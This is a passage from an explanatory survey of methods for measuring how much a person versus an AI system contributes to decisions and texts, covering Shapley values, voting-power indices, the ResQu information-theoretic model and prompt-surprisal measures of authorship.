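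The philosopher Elliott Sober's 1988 paper *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* compares this question with one in physics. When gravity and an electric force act on the same particle, Newtonian mechanics gives the size of each force and a rule for adding them, so we can say how much each contributed to the particle's acceleration. We have no such rule for the choice of Birch. The manager's priorities have no fixed strength that we could measure without a shortlist and then add to the strength of the agent's contribution.

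*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) accepts that in a single case it makes no sense to give genes more credit than environment, or the reverse, and argues that even across a population, analysis of variance measures causal strength badly. A company could still ask how much the manager improves reports on average, as long as it says how often the agent is there to help.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, apply the question to their own article. They imagine that A had the guiding idea but did almost no work, that B put in most of the hours on tasks someone else could have done, such as the bibliography, and that C wrote most of the words. Each contributed the most by one measure, and Baron and colleagues see no sensible way to choose which measure is the degree of causation. They also think we don't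 need one. If A deserves thanks because the paper would not have existed without her idea, we can thank her for that, and saying that she was "more of a cause" adds nothing.

They also argue that no method can combine the measures into an overall ranking. Suppose the three authors, A, B and C, rank in that order on ideas, in the order B, C, A on hours, and in the order C, A, B on words. A beats B on two of the three measures, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so following the majority of measures doesn't produce a ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more people to rank, no method can simultaneously produce a ranking from every possible combination of results, follow the measures when they all agree, compare two people without regard to a third, and avoid letting one measure decide everything.

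This argument is weaker when the influence is divided between one person and one AI system, because majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions when there are only two candidates. His theorem also assumes that each measure gives only a ranking, whereas hours and words are quantities that we could convert to a common scale. But somebody would then have to decide how many hours are worth one good idea, and that decision could determine who gets the larger share.

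### Replies in favour of shares

In *Causal Contribution* (2016), Kaiserman agrees that causation has no degrees but holds that causes can contribute to different extents. Baron and colleagues illustrate his view with two people, Alice and Bob, who together surround a tree. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it. Kaiserman analyses the extent of a contribution in terms of probability.

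Braham and van Hees list every group of actual actions that was sufficient for the outcome, then count how many of those groups would have stopped being sufficient without a given party's action. A party's share is its count divided by the sum of all parties' counts. For example, a five-member committee passes a proposal if member 1 or at least three of the other four vote for it. If all five vote for it, member 1's vote is necessary to 11 sufficient groups and each other member's vote to 3, so member 1's share is 11/(11 + 4 × 3), or about 48%.

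The result depends on which groups we count. If we count only groups with no superfluous members, member 1's share drops to 1/13, or 8%. Braham and van Hees reject that version because she could have passed the proposal alone. The Shapley value would give her 60%, but they don't use it either, because they see no reason to expect causes to be linear. Combining two situations creates a new causal structure, and a party's contribution to it need not equal the sum of its contributions to the original two.

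*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) sets out axioms that a measure of causal contribution should satisfy, and proposes a Shapley value based on interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value instead of observing whatever value it takes. For the supplier reports, this would mean assigning the manager and the agent to reports at random instead of comparing the reports they happened to work on. If the manager tends to take the hard reports, an observed score of 40 for her working alone would understate what she can do. Interventions can therefore give every row of the table a causal interpretation, but calculating a share from the rows still requires an averaging rule.

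One can also defend a share without claiming that it describes a causal fact. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls the Shapley value "an a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player". Two friends who share a taxi can use it to split the fare without believing that each caused a certain number of miles. The manager and the company could likewise agree in advance to divide bonuses by the Shapley value. The 37.5% would then be the portion the manager is owed under that agreement, not a measure of how much of the report she determined.

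### Vetoes and the power to propose

In many human-AI workflows, the agent proposes something and a person approves or rejects it. Political scientists study such arrangements with a table showing whether each group of voters wins or loses. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the Shapley value calculated from that table, which is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which the voter turns a losing group into a winning one. The voter's Banzhaf index is the number of winning groups that would lose without that voter, divided by the sum of these counts for all voters.

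Suppose a contract needs the manager's approval and that of at least one of two AI reviewers. The winning groups are the manager with either reviewer and all three together. The manager is necessary to all three groups, while each reviewer is necessary to only one, so her Banzhaf index is 3/5, or 60%. If the three join one at a time, she turns a losing group into a winning one in four of the six possible orders, all except the two in which she joins first. Her Shapley–Shubik index is therefore 4/6, or 67%.

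Both indices depend only on the rules, not on how anyone votes. If the AI reviewers approve everything, the manager alone decides which contracts go through, but her indices are the same as if she approved everything and left the decision to the reviewers.

The indices also don't depend on who chooses the proposal. Suppose the agent proposes one supplier to the manager, who can approve it or keep her present one. A new contract needs both of them to agree, so each has an index of 50%. She values her present supplier at 50, Cobalt at 55 and Birch at 90, but the agent ranks Cobalt first and proposes it. She approves because she prefers Cobalt to her present supplier. If she made the proposal and the agent could only approve or reject it, she would propose Birch and get it, as long as the agent also ranked Birch above the present supplier. The indices are 50% each under both arrangements, though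 the company ends up with a different supplier.

How much her veto is worth depends on what happens after she uses it, which the indices don't reflect. If the agent must then make another proposal, she can keep vetoing until it proposes Birch. If the present contract expires tonight and having no supplier is worth 0 to her, she will accept almost any proposal.

Measures based on actual actions can also understate the importance of an unused veto. Braham and van Hees describe a junior officer who orders soldiers to execute a prisoner while a senior officer, whom the soldiers would have obeyed, stays silent. Their measure gives the two officers equal shares, but they consider the senior officer clearly more responsible because he had the authority to stop the execution. A manager who silently watches an AI agent place an order is in a similar position to the senior officer.

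### Responsibility when outcomes are uncertain

The Shapley value can also divide responsibility for an outcome that depends partly on chance. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026), Chunyan Mu and Muhammad Najib first apply the NESS test to strategies, so that an agent is responsible if its strategy is a necessary part of a set that guarantees the outcome. They then use the Shapley value to measure how much each agent raised the outcome's probability.

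In one example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. When braking, car 1 slides and fails to stop 20% of the time, and car 2 does so 60% of the time. One car stopping is enough to prevent a crash, but neither brakes.

To fill in the table, Mu and Najib assume that any car outside the group does whatever makes a crash least likely, which here means braking:

| Cars that keep their actual strategy of not braking | Probability of a crash |
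|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 only | 0.6 |
| Car 2 only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

Car 1 raises the probability by 0.48 if it comes first and by 0.8 if it comes second, so its degree of responsibility is the average, 0.64. Car 2 raises it by 0.08 or 0.4, which gives 0.24. The two degrees add up to 0.88, not 1, because there would have been a 12% chance of a crash even if both cars had braked. Both cars did the same thing, but car 1 gets the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. By the same reasoning, an expert who skips a check would get more of the blame than a weak AI system that also skips it.

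The degrees depend on what we assume absent cars would do. If we replace an absent car with one that brakes only half the time, the degrees fall to 0.36 and 0.16. Mu and Najib suggest that for a desirable outcome we could assume that absent agents do their best to bring it about. That would be a poor way to give credit, because nobody can improve on the best possible behaviour, so nobody could earn a positive share.

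### What replaces the missing person?

The same choice affects the supplier reports. In the first table, "without the manager" meant that nobody did her part. The company could instead compare her with an average colleague or with a second AI system. Suppose the colleague scores 30 alone and 76 with the agent, and the second system scores 60 alone and 70 with the agent. The manager still scores 40 alone and 80 with the agent. Nothing replaces the agent when it is absent.

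| What replaces the manager | Replacement alone | Replacement with the agent | Points to divide | Manager's Shapley value | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 60 | 80 | 30 | 37.5% |
| An average colleague | 30 | 76 | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| A second AI system | 60 | 70 | 20 | −5 | −25% |

The number of points to divide changes with the baseline because efficiency requires the shares to add up to the improvement over that baseline. Compared with the average colleague, the manager adds 10 points without the agent and 4 with it, for an average of 7 of the 50 points. Compared with the second AI system, she scores 20 points lower without the agent and 10 higher with it, for an average of −5. The agent then gets 25 of the 20 points, or 125%. These shares still add up to one, but they can't be decision shares, which have to lie between 0 and 1.

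Her negative share would also be a bad reason to replace her. The −5 is an average that includes a case where the company has no agent. The company does use the agent, and with it she produces a report that scores 80, against 70 for the second system.

Each baseline suits a different decision. A company deciding whether it needs anyone in the manager's role should compare having her with having nobody, while one choosing between employees should compare her with a colleague. A company considering automating her part should compare her with the AI system that would take over. Her measured share of the same report can then fall when a better system comes out, even though she has done nothing differently.

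## How much of the uncertainty about a decision does the person account for?

To calculate the Shapley value, we need a score for what each party would have achieved alone, which companies rarely have. For a decision that a person makes hundreds of times with the same AI system, such as whether to approve a loan, we can instead use the record of what the system recommended and what the person did. If we can predict her decisions perfectly from the recommendations, she seems to have added nothing. If the recommendations don't help us predict her decisions at all, the decisions seem to be entirely hers.

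### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turned this idea into a number between 0 and 1. They divide the work of a person and a machine into four stages:

| Stage | Machine's variables | Person's variables |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Y₁, …, Yₘ | X₁, …, Xₘ |
| Analyse it, giving each possible state of the world a probability | Yₐ | Xₐ |
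| Select an action | Yₛ | Xₛ |
| Carry out an action | Z (one action for both) | Z |

Either party can use the other's results, so a loan officer may start her analysis from the system's. The action carried out, Z, depends on what both parties selected and on whose choice prevails. The person's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

H(Z) is the entropy of the action. The numerator is a conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the action that remains for somebody who knows all the machine's variables. Douer and Meyer attribute all of this remaining uncertainty to the person. The person's share is 0 if the machine's variables determine the action, and 1 if they don't help predict it.

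Often the machine only makes a recommendation, Y, and the person's choice, X, is final. The formula then reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X).

Suppose an AI system recommends approving half of all loan applications, and the loan officer departs from its recommendation at random 10% of the time. She also approves half of the applications, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, we can predict her decision with 90% accuracy, so H(X | Y) is 0.47 bits. Her share is therefore 0.47, even though 90% of her decisions match the AI's.

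Here is her share for other rates of departure:

| How often she departs from the AI | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| Always | 0 |

A loan officer who always does the opposite of what the AI recommends scores 0, the same as one who always follows the recommendation. In both cases the recommendation fixes the decision, even though the first officer reverses it on every loan.

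The share also depends on how varied the recommendations are. If the AI recommends approval 99% of the time and the officer still departs from its recommendation at random in 10% of cases, her share is 0.95. She treats the recommendations as before, but they now vary so little that knowing them removes almost no uncertainty about her decision. Lewontin's criticism of analysis of variance applies here too.

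### Weapons with a human in the loop

Douer and Meyer applied the model to an autonomous weapon that detects objects, classifies each one as a target or not, and involves a human operator before it attacks. The operator sees the classification and has some information of her own. She can always overrule the system, so her share would be 100% if we counted final decisions.

They describe each party's accuracy by its sensitivity, d′, the distance in standard deviations between its average reading for targets and its average reading for non-targets. A detector with no bias toward either answer classifies 69% of objects correctly if its d′ is 1, and 87% if its d′ is 2.3. The calculation assumes that a fifth of the objects are targets, that the operator and the system observe unrelated features, and that the operator knows how accurate the system is and combines the evidence perfectly.

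The operator's share of the uncertainty is below 20% if the system is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and close to 0 if it is more than three times as sensitive. When they are equally sensitive, her share is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, since a poor system gives her little reason to change her mind. Her share also rises if she and the system's designers have different priorities. For example, with a system three times as sensitive as she is, her share is under 10% when both require similar evidence before attacking, but 40–50% when one requires evidence more than ten times as strong as the other does.

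When Douer and Meyer wrote, US policy required that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and British policy was that weapons would always be under human control. Their hypothetical weapon complies with both policies, even when the operator's share is close to 0. They conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, and that the operator may be legally blamed for results she barely influenced. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) extends the argument to Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An institution can comply by adding a person, who will probably rely largely on the system's output.

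An operator with a small average share can still be useful. Suppose she overrules the system in one case in a thousand, and each time prevents an attack on civilians. If the system recommends attacking half the time, her share is only about 1%, because the formula doesn't account for the stakes. Requiring a larger share could also do harm, since the easiest way to raise the operator's share is to give her a worse system.

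The model gives her the same share whether the weapon waits for her approval or attacks unless she stops it, because she has the same information in both cases. But people may behave differently in the two roles. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 400 participants a detection task with automated help. Participants tended to contribute less to the outcome when they supervised automation that made the decisions than when it only advised them.

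### How people behave in the laboratory

The weapon calculation assumes a perfectly rational operator. To see how real people compare, Douer and Meyer ran two experiments in which students played quality inspectors in a factory.

In the first experiment, 60 students classified rectangles of different lengths as intact or defective items. Defective items made up 40% of the total and were longer on average, but the lengths of the two kinds overlapped. A red or green square showed an automated classifier's classification of each item. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

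Half the students had a hard version of the task (d′ = 1) and half an easy one (d′ = 2.3). Each student did 100 trials with a poor classifier (d′ = 1) and 100 with a good one (d′ = 2.3), and the first 50 trials with each were mainly for learning. The students then rated their own contribution with each classifier on a scale from 1 to 7.

In the second experiment, 30 other students did the hard version with two good classifiers. One used the same threshold as in the first experiment. The other used a more cautious threshold, which flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of intact ones.

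| Experiment | Task | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share | Self-rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Hard | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | Easy | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Hard | Good | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Hard | Good but very cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The correlation between predicted and measured shares is 0.98, so the model predicts very well which situations lead people to contribute more. It predicts the size of the contribution less well. In both experiments, students with the hard task and a good classifier had a measured share more than 30 percentage points above the prediction. Douer and Meyer think these students overestimated their own ability. The students reached a combined sensitivity of 2.0 with the good classifier, which had 2.3 on its own. They would have done better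 by ignoring the rectangles and copying the classifier, so their extra share was largely interference that made the results worse.

The self-ratings also followed the measured shares closely, with a correlation of 0.94. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that people changed their ratings considerably when they saw an analysis of their own conversations. But the correlation compares group averages, which can be accurate even if many individuals are wrong, and the inspectors had a simple task with immediate feedback. Their ratings also depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on how much they had contributed.

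### Judging a single decision

An average share can be a poor guide to a single accident. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studied an Israeli dairy where an operator starts an automatic wash when a sensor reports that a milk container is empty. About once a month, one of the thirty sensors fails and gives a false report. Even so, 99.975% of alerts are true, and the container is empty 99.8% of the time even when the operator suspects that it still holds milk. Washing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and checking an empty one costs 750. The operator should therefore start the wash after every alert, which makes his share 0.

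Douer and colleagues then asked five of the dairy's staff about a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance officer, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers. Only the control-room operator thought his responsibility was low. In one sense the four were right, because his action was pivotal, meaning that the milk would have survived if he had gone to check. The measure's value of 0 describes the policy of obeying all alerts, averaged over thousands of them, and doesn't measure the effect of his action that morning.

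Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, developed measures for investigating past events. They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. A bank with a long record of such warnings and its staff's responses can use the ResQu formula to calculate the staff's average share. For a single event, Douer and Meyer instead propose measuring the person's share in forming the information behind the decision and how reasonable her action was.

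Their numerical example is abstract, but it could describe a fraud check. Suppose a fifth of the trades that an analyst examines are fraudulent. A system flags 69% of the fraudulent trades and 7% of the honest ones, and it has flagged the trade the analyst is now examining. The probability of fraud is 72% given the flag alone and 1% given the analyst's own evidence alone. It is 8% if the two are combined perfectly. The analyst clears the trade, which turns out to be fraudulent.

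To find her share in forming the information, we measure how far the combined estimate is from each of the separate ones. Douer and Meyer use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. The formula is

share = D(combined, system only) / [D(combined, system only) + D(combined, own evidence only)].

The distances are 0.58 and 0.16, so her share is about 79%. Her share is high because her evidence was so strong that the flag barely changed the combined estimate, even though the system is generally more accurate than she is.

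An action's reasonableness is e raised to its expected value, divided by e raised to the expected value of the best available action. If a correct decision is worth 10, a false alarm −10 and a missed fraud −20, clearing the trade has an expected value of 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6, and blocking it has an expected value of 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4. Her decision to clear the trade scores 1 because it was the best action available, even though it led to a loss. Blocking it would have scored e⁻¹⁶, which is practically 0.

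This score depends on the units in which we express the payoffs. If we divide them all by ten, for example by counting in tens of dollars instead of dollars, the reasonableness of blocking the trade rises from almost 0 to 0.20. Neither measure depends on what the analyst was thinking. If she had never read the evidence on her screen and had cleared the trade by clicking the wrong button, her share would still be 79% and her reasonableness 1.

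### When the probabilities change or nobody knows them

The average share assumes stationarity, meaning that the probabilities stay the same over time, and ergodicity, meaning that they can be estimated from a long enough record. People who work with AI often violate the first assumption because they learn, get tired or begin to trust the system. For example, suppose the loan officer departs from the AI at random 20% of the time in January and never in February. Her share is 0.72 in January and 0 in February, an average of 0.36. Pooling the two months gives a departure rate of 10% and a share of 0.47, which is higher than that average. Douer and Meyer recommend limiting the calculation to stable periods, or repeating it over time to see whether the result becomes stable.

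Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, modeled decisions in which conditions change along the way. Their model uses causation strength, a measure of how strongly one thing causes another, and they tested it on a choice between two categories. They found that automation influences people substantially only if it is very sensitive, and even then it is unlikely to change a highly sensitive person's original position. A small loss of the person's ability, for example through fatigue, can therefore greatly increase the automation's influence. Saad and Meyer call this a "Responsibility Cliff". An operator's share at the start of a night shift may be a poor estimate of her share at the end.

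The probabilities are also hard to obtain outside a laboratory. Douer and Meyer chose the accuracy of their classifiers, but in the dairy they had to rely on the operators' estimate that they could judge a container correctly 90% of the time. They suggest testing how much different assumptions change the result. This works well in the dairy, where the alerts are so reliable that the operator should obey them even if he is somewhat better at judging than he thinks. It would work less well for the loan officer, whose share rises from 0.08 to 0.47 as her rate of departure goes from 1% to 10%.

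### Random departures and independent agreement

Suppose two loan officers each depart from the AI's recommendation in 10% of cases, equally often in each direction. One rolls a ten-sided die to decide when. The other reads every file and overrules the AI when she finds something it missed. Both get a share of 0.47, because the formula uses only how often each recommendation occurs with each decision. Douer and Meyer's model assumes that the combined system has no noise and that all the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from the person, so it counts the randomness of the die as human influence.

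We could separate the officers by recording the evidence that each of them had, E. The uncertainty that remains after the recommendation then has two parts:

H(X | Y) = [H(X | Y) − H(X | Y, E)] + H(X | Y, E).

The bracketed term is the uncertainty that the officer's evidence removes, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains. If the careful officer's evidence fully determines when she overrules the AI, the bracketed term is 0.47 bits for her and 0 for the officer with the die. But measuring this term requires a record of everything that influenced her, and much of an experienced officer's judgement may depend on things she couldn't write down.

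Agreement causes the opposite problem. An expert who studies every file and always reaches the same conclusion as an accurate AI gets a share of 0, and so does a clerk who copies the AI without opening a file. Yet only the expert would keep making the same decisions if the AI broke down. The ResQu formula measures only what the person adds once the AI's contribution is known, as though she always joined second in the orderings used to compute the Shapley value. If we started with the expert's independent judgement instead, the AI would get 0.

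*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines an overlap coefficient as the share of the AI's cues that the person already knows. If the AI relies on ten facts about an applicant and the expert already knows nine, the coefficient is 0.9. This shows that the AI told her little that was new, but not that she used what she knew. Having her write down her own decision before she sees the AI's, as participants do in some experiments on reliance, would help show whether she did.

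### Unique, shared and joint information

Partial information decomposition is an attempt to keep these kinds of contribution apart. Williams and Beer introduced it in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). It starts from mutual information, the uncertainty about one variable that we remove by learning another, written I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X), and divides what two sources tell us about an outcome into four parts:

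- Information unique to the first source.
- Information unique to the second source.
- Shared information, which either source would provide alone.
- Joint information, which is available only from both sources together.

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down et al., 2026) illustrates shared and joint information with a pair of letters. If both letters contain the same message, the information is shared. If one contains an encrypted message and the other contains instructions for decrypting it, the information is joint, because neither letter is useful without the other.

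For a manager's vote M, an AI reviewer's vote A and an outcome Z, the parts must satisfy three equations:

I(M; Z) = shared + unique to M

I(A; Z) = shared + unique to A

I(M, A; Z) = shared + unique to M + unique to A + joint

If the two votes completely determine the outcome, the numerator of the manager's ResQu share is her unique information plus all the joint information, without the shared information. The expert who always agrees with the AI gets 0 because all her information is shared.

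The difficulty is that there are four unknowns and only three equations. Suppose a contract goes ahead only if both the manager and the AI reviewer approve it, and each approves half the time, independently of the other. The outcome then has 0.811 bits of entropy, and each vote alone removes 0.311 of them. The equations allow both of these solutions, and everything in between:

| | Least shared information | Most shared information |
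|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0 | 0.311 |
| Unique to the manager | 0.311 | 0 |
| Unique to the AI reviewer | 0.311 | 0 |
| Joint | 0.189 | 0.500 |
| Total | 0.811 | 0.811 |

The manager's unique information is anywhere from 0 to 38% of the total, depending on how we define "shared". Her ResQu share is 62% under every definition, because any reduction in her unique information increases the joint information by the same amount. But if we calculated the AI reviewer's share the same way, it would also be 62%, and the two shares would add up to 123% before rounding.

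To get a single answer, researchers have to add a definition of shared information, and they don't agree on one. Williams and Beer's definition soon met a counterexample in which the outcome is a record of both votes and the votes are independent coin tosses. Neither vote contains any information about the other, so it seems obvious that they share none, yet the definition gives one bit. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. Researchers have also proved that several properties they want in a definition are incompatible, so no definition can have them all.

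Adding a third party, such as a separate fact-checking program, makes the information harder to split. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proved that one prominent way of splitting the information from two sources can't be extended to more sources in Williams and Beer's scheme without some parts becoming negative. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) shows that the standard axioms themselves can conflict when there are three sources, because the parts can add up to more than the whole.

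Researchers have nevertheless begun to use the method on human-AI teams. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that the usual experiments, which compare people working alone with people using AI, can't show whether the AI replaced people's contribution, added to it, or whether the two together produced something neither could have alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) decomposes the information that people and an AI system provided about whether their final answer was correct. The AI's unique information was 0 and the people's was positive, which the paper takes as evidence that people were not merely adopting the AI's answers.

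That conclusion is plausible, but a value of 0 for unique information is easy to misread. The paper uses Bertschinger and colleagues' 2014 definition, under which two sources have no unique information if each has the same statistical relationship to the outcome. Under this definition, the manager in the contract example would have 0 bits of unique information, even though she can veto every contract.

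## How much of a text's information came from the person's prompt?

The ResQu model requires a long record of repeated decisions to estimate probabilities, but people usually write a given text only once. A language model can supply the probabilities instead, because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to calculate how much of the information in an AI-assisted text came from the person's prompt.

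### Surprisal with and without the prompt

The surprisal of a token is the uncertainty we remove by seeing it, which is log₂(1/p) bits for a token with probability p. Suppose the manager asks a model to write to Birch about delivery times. Without her prompt, the name "Birch" might have a probability of 1/1,024 at the point where it appears, a surprisal of 10 bits. With the prompt, its probability might be 1/2, a surprisal of 1 bit, so the prompt removes 9 of the 10 bits.

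The surprisal of a whole text is the sum over its tokens. Xie and colleagues define

human contribution = (surprisal without the prompt − surprisal with the prompt) / surprisal without the prompt.

If a letter has a surprisal of 400 bits without the prompt and 100 bits with it, the human contribution is (400 − 100)/400 = 75%. The other 100 bits come from choices the prompt left open, and the measure attributes them to the AI. ResQu instead attributes the leftover uncertainty to the person.

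### Tests on drafts, summaries and titles

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 each of news articles, scientific paper abstracts, patent abstracts and poems. For each item, they gave a model the full text to polish, then only a summary, then only the title and finally, except for poems, a subject of a few words. The news articles averaged 533 words, their summaries 78 and their titles 9. The measured contribution generally fell at each step, as it should if the measure reflects how much the person supplied.

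Xie and colleagues generated texts with six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. They used Llama and Mixtral as surrogates to calculate the surprisal of text from the other models, because companies often don't release the probabilities behind a chatbot's output. The same ordering appeared with every pair of models. The first version of the paper came out in 2024 and all six models are now old, so the tests don't show how well a surrogate would work for text from current ones.

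*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) reports a replication with Llama 3.1 8B on 30 news items, in which the person's average contribution was 85% for polishing a full draft, 71% for a summary, 54% for a title and 49% for a subject. A few words could account for nearly half of the information in a news article partly because, without a prompt, nothing indicates that the text will be a news article, so the person gets credit for that information too.

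Three annotators also judged 1,500 pairs of cases, each case a prompt and its output, for which one had more human contribution. The majority judgment matched the measure on 95.93% of the pairs. But Xie and colleagues used only pairs whose measured contributions differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements came at gaps below 0.2. The result therefore provides little evidence about close cases, or about cases where people would see a difference but the measured contributions are the same.

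Amin and colleagues raise the more basic problem that the ordering and the annotators' judgements would look the same whether the measure tracked ideas or only text that is easy to copy. This is because a summary contains more of the article's ideas than a title does, as well as more information.

Xie and colleagues also tried the measure on 2,500 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. One user pasted in a story about a gifted young translator and asked for a version in the second person. The human contribution was 92.86%. Another user asked for a 50-word description of an animal that is half elephant and half mouse, and the human contribution was 16.14%. Both numbers are plausible as measures of information, but the calculation doesn't show whether the first user wrote the story, and the second user scored low despite inventing the animal.

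### When only the finished text is available

A teacher usually has a student's essay but not the prompt. The same essay could have come from a one-line request or from an instruction to repeat a finished text word for word, and the second prompt would give a measured human contribution of nearly 100%. Xie and colleagues therefore estimate the minimum human contribution, which is the smallest share of the information a person must have supplied for the model to plausibly produce the text.

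They consider a prompt plausible if it brings the text's average surprisal per token below a threshold. To set the threshold, they had the model answer the 2,500 WildChat requests five times each, then took the average surprisal per token plus one standard deviation. For Llama 3.1 this came to 0.79 bits. The formula is

minimum human contribution = 1 − threshold / average surprisal per token without a prompt.

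A text that averages 2 bits per token has a minimum of 1 − 0.79/2, or about 60%, and one that averages 0.6 bits has a minimum of −32%. A negative value means the text is below the 0.79-bit threshold even without a prompt, so the model could plausibly have written it with almost no human input. These estimates agreed with the annotators on 92.87% of the same pairs.

The estimated minimum can be higher than the contribution we would calculate from the actual prompt, because the threshold is only one standard deviation above the average and some genuine outputs exceed it. The estimate also depends only on how predictable the wording is, which helps it work as an AI-text detector but means that unusual wording raises the score no matter who chose it. *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text* (2025) instead uses regression to predict the percentage of human involvement, and marks the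 words that the person probably supplied.

### Changing the output but not the person's input

When Xie and colleagues asked for longer texts from the same titles, the person's measured contribution fell because the model had more to fill in. It also fell when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. Both results follow from the definition, but they mean a person's share can shrink because somebody changed a setting. Asking for a formal, informal, vivid or objective style made little difference.

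They also simulated three-round conversations, using the version of the measure that needs only the text. The estimated contribution usually fell when the second or third request was for more detail, and barely changed when it was to correct grammar. It often rose when the request was to correct hallucinations, which are false statements made up by a model. The rise shows only that the new wording was less predictable. Xie and colleagues suggest that the corrected text was more clearly rooted in what the person had provided, but the person had provided nothing new, and this version of the measure can't separate the person's facts from the model's.

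Finally, they tried to inflate the score by adding "Always choose words you rarely use" or "Mimic human writing" to the prompt. Neither instruction had much effect.

### Random codes and pasted prompts

Amin and colleagues found a much more effective trick. They added eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to requests that gave only an article's title, and told the model to include them. With Llama 3.1, the average human contribution over 300 articles rose from 55% to 75%. In their smaller replication, the codes raised the score by 20 percentage points, while replacing the title with a summary of the key ideas raised it by only 17.

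The trick works because the codes are easy to copy from the prompt but almost impossible to predict without it. A text's human contribution score is the average of its parts' scores, weighted by their surprisal. Suppose the body of an article has 400 bits of surprisal and scores 40%, and the codes add 100 bits and score 95%. The whole text then scores 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 95% = 51%.

An important idea may have very little surprisal. Suppose a loan officer tells a model to write a report recommending rejection, and the model would otherwise have recommended rejection half the time. Her decision contributes 1 bit, whereas a code of eight random capital letters and digits contributes up to 41 bits, even if it means nothing.

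Amin and colleagues accept that the person supplied the codes, and that in a laboratory protocol a code might matter more than the prose around it. In a news article, however, the codes add nothing to the events or the argument. Subtler tricks had much less effect in their tests. Requiring two rare words raised the score by about 3 points, and requiring two common words raised it nearly as much. Adding codes to a polished full draft did not raise its score, which was already high.

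Newer models have this weakness too. Amin and colleagues tested seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.2, all from 2026. The same DeepSeek articles with codes averaged 85% when the calculation used the full prompt and 15% when it left out the codes. A company that stores the full prompt and a teacher who has only part of it could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same essay.

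The measure also counts everything in the prompt as the person's, even if an AI wrote it. Suppose the manager has one AI system write a report, then pastes it into another and asks it to improve the wording. Her measured contribution might be around 85%, the average for polishing a full draft, although she wrote only the two requests. The second system's prompt and output would be the same if she had written the same draft herself.

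Amin and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the prompt and the text can avoid this problem. If the true contribution could be either 75% or 0, the safest estimate is 37.5%, which is wrong by 37.5 percentage points in either case. A better language model might show which case is more common, but not which one happened.

### Choosing among drafts

A person can also shape a text without writing any of it. Suppose the agent writes eight versions of the supplier report, each recommending a different firm, and the manager picks the one that recommends Birch. Her choice among eight drafts supplies at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the report has a surprisal of 400 bits, that is less than 1% of the total. Xie and colleagues' formula doesn't count her choice, because it isn't part of the prompt.

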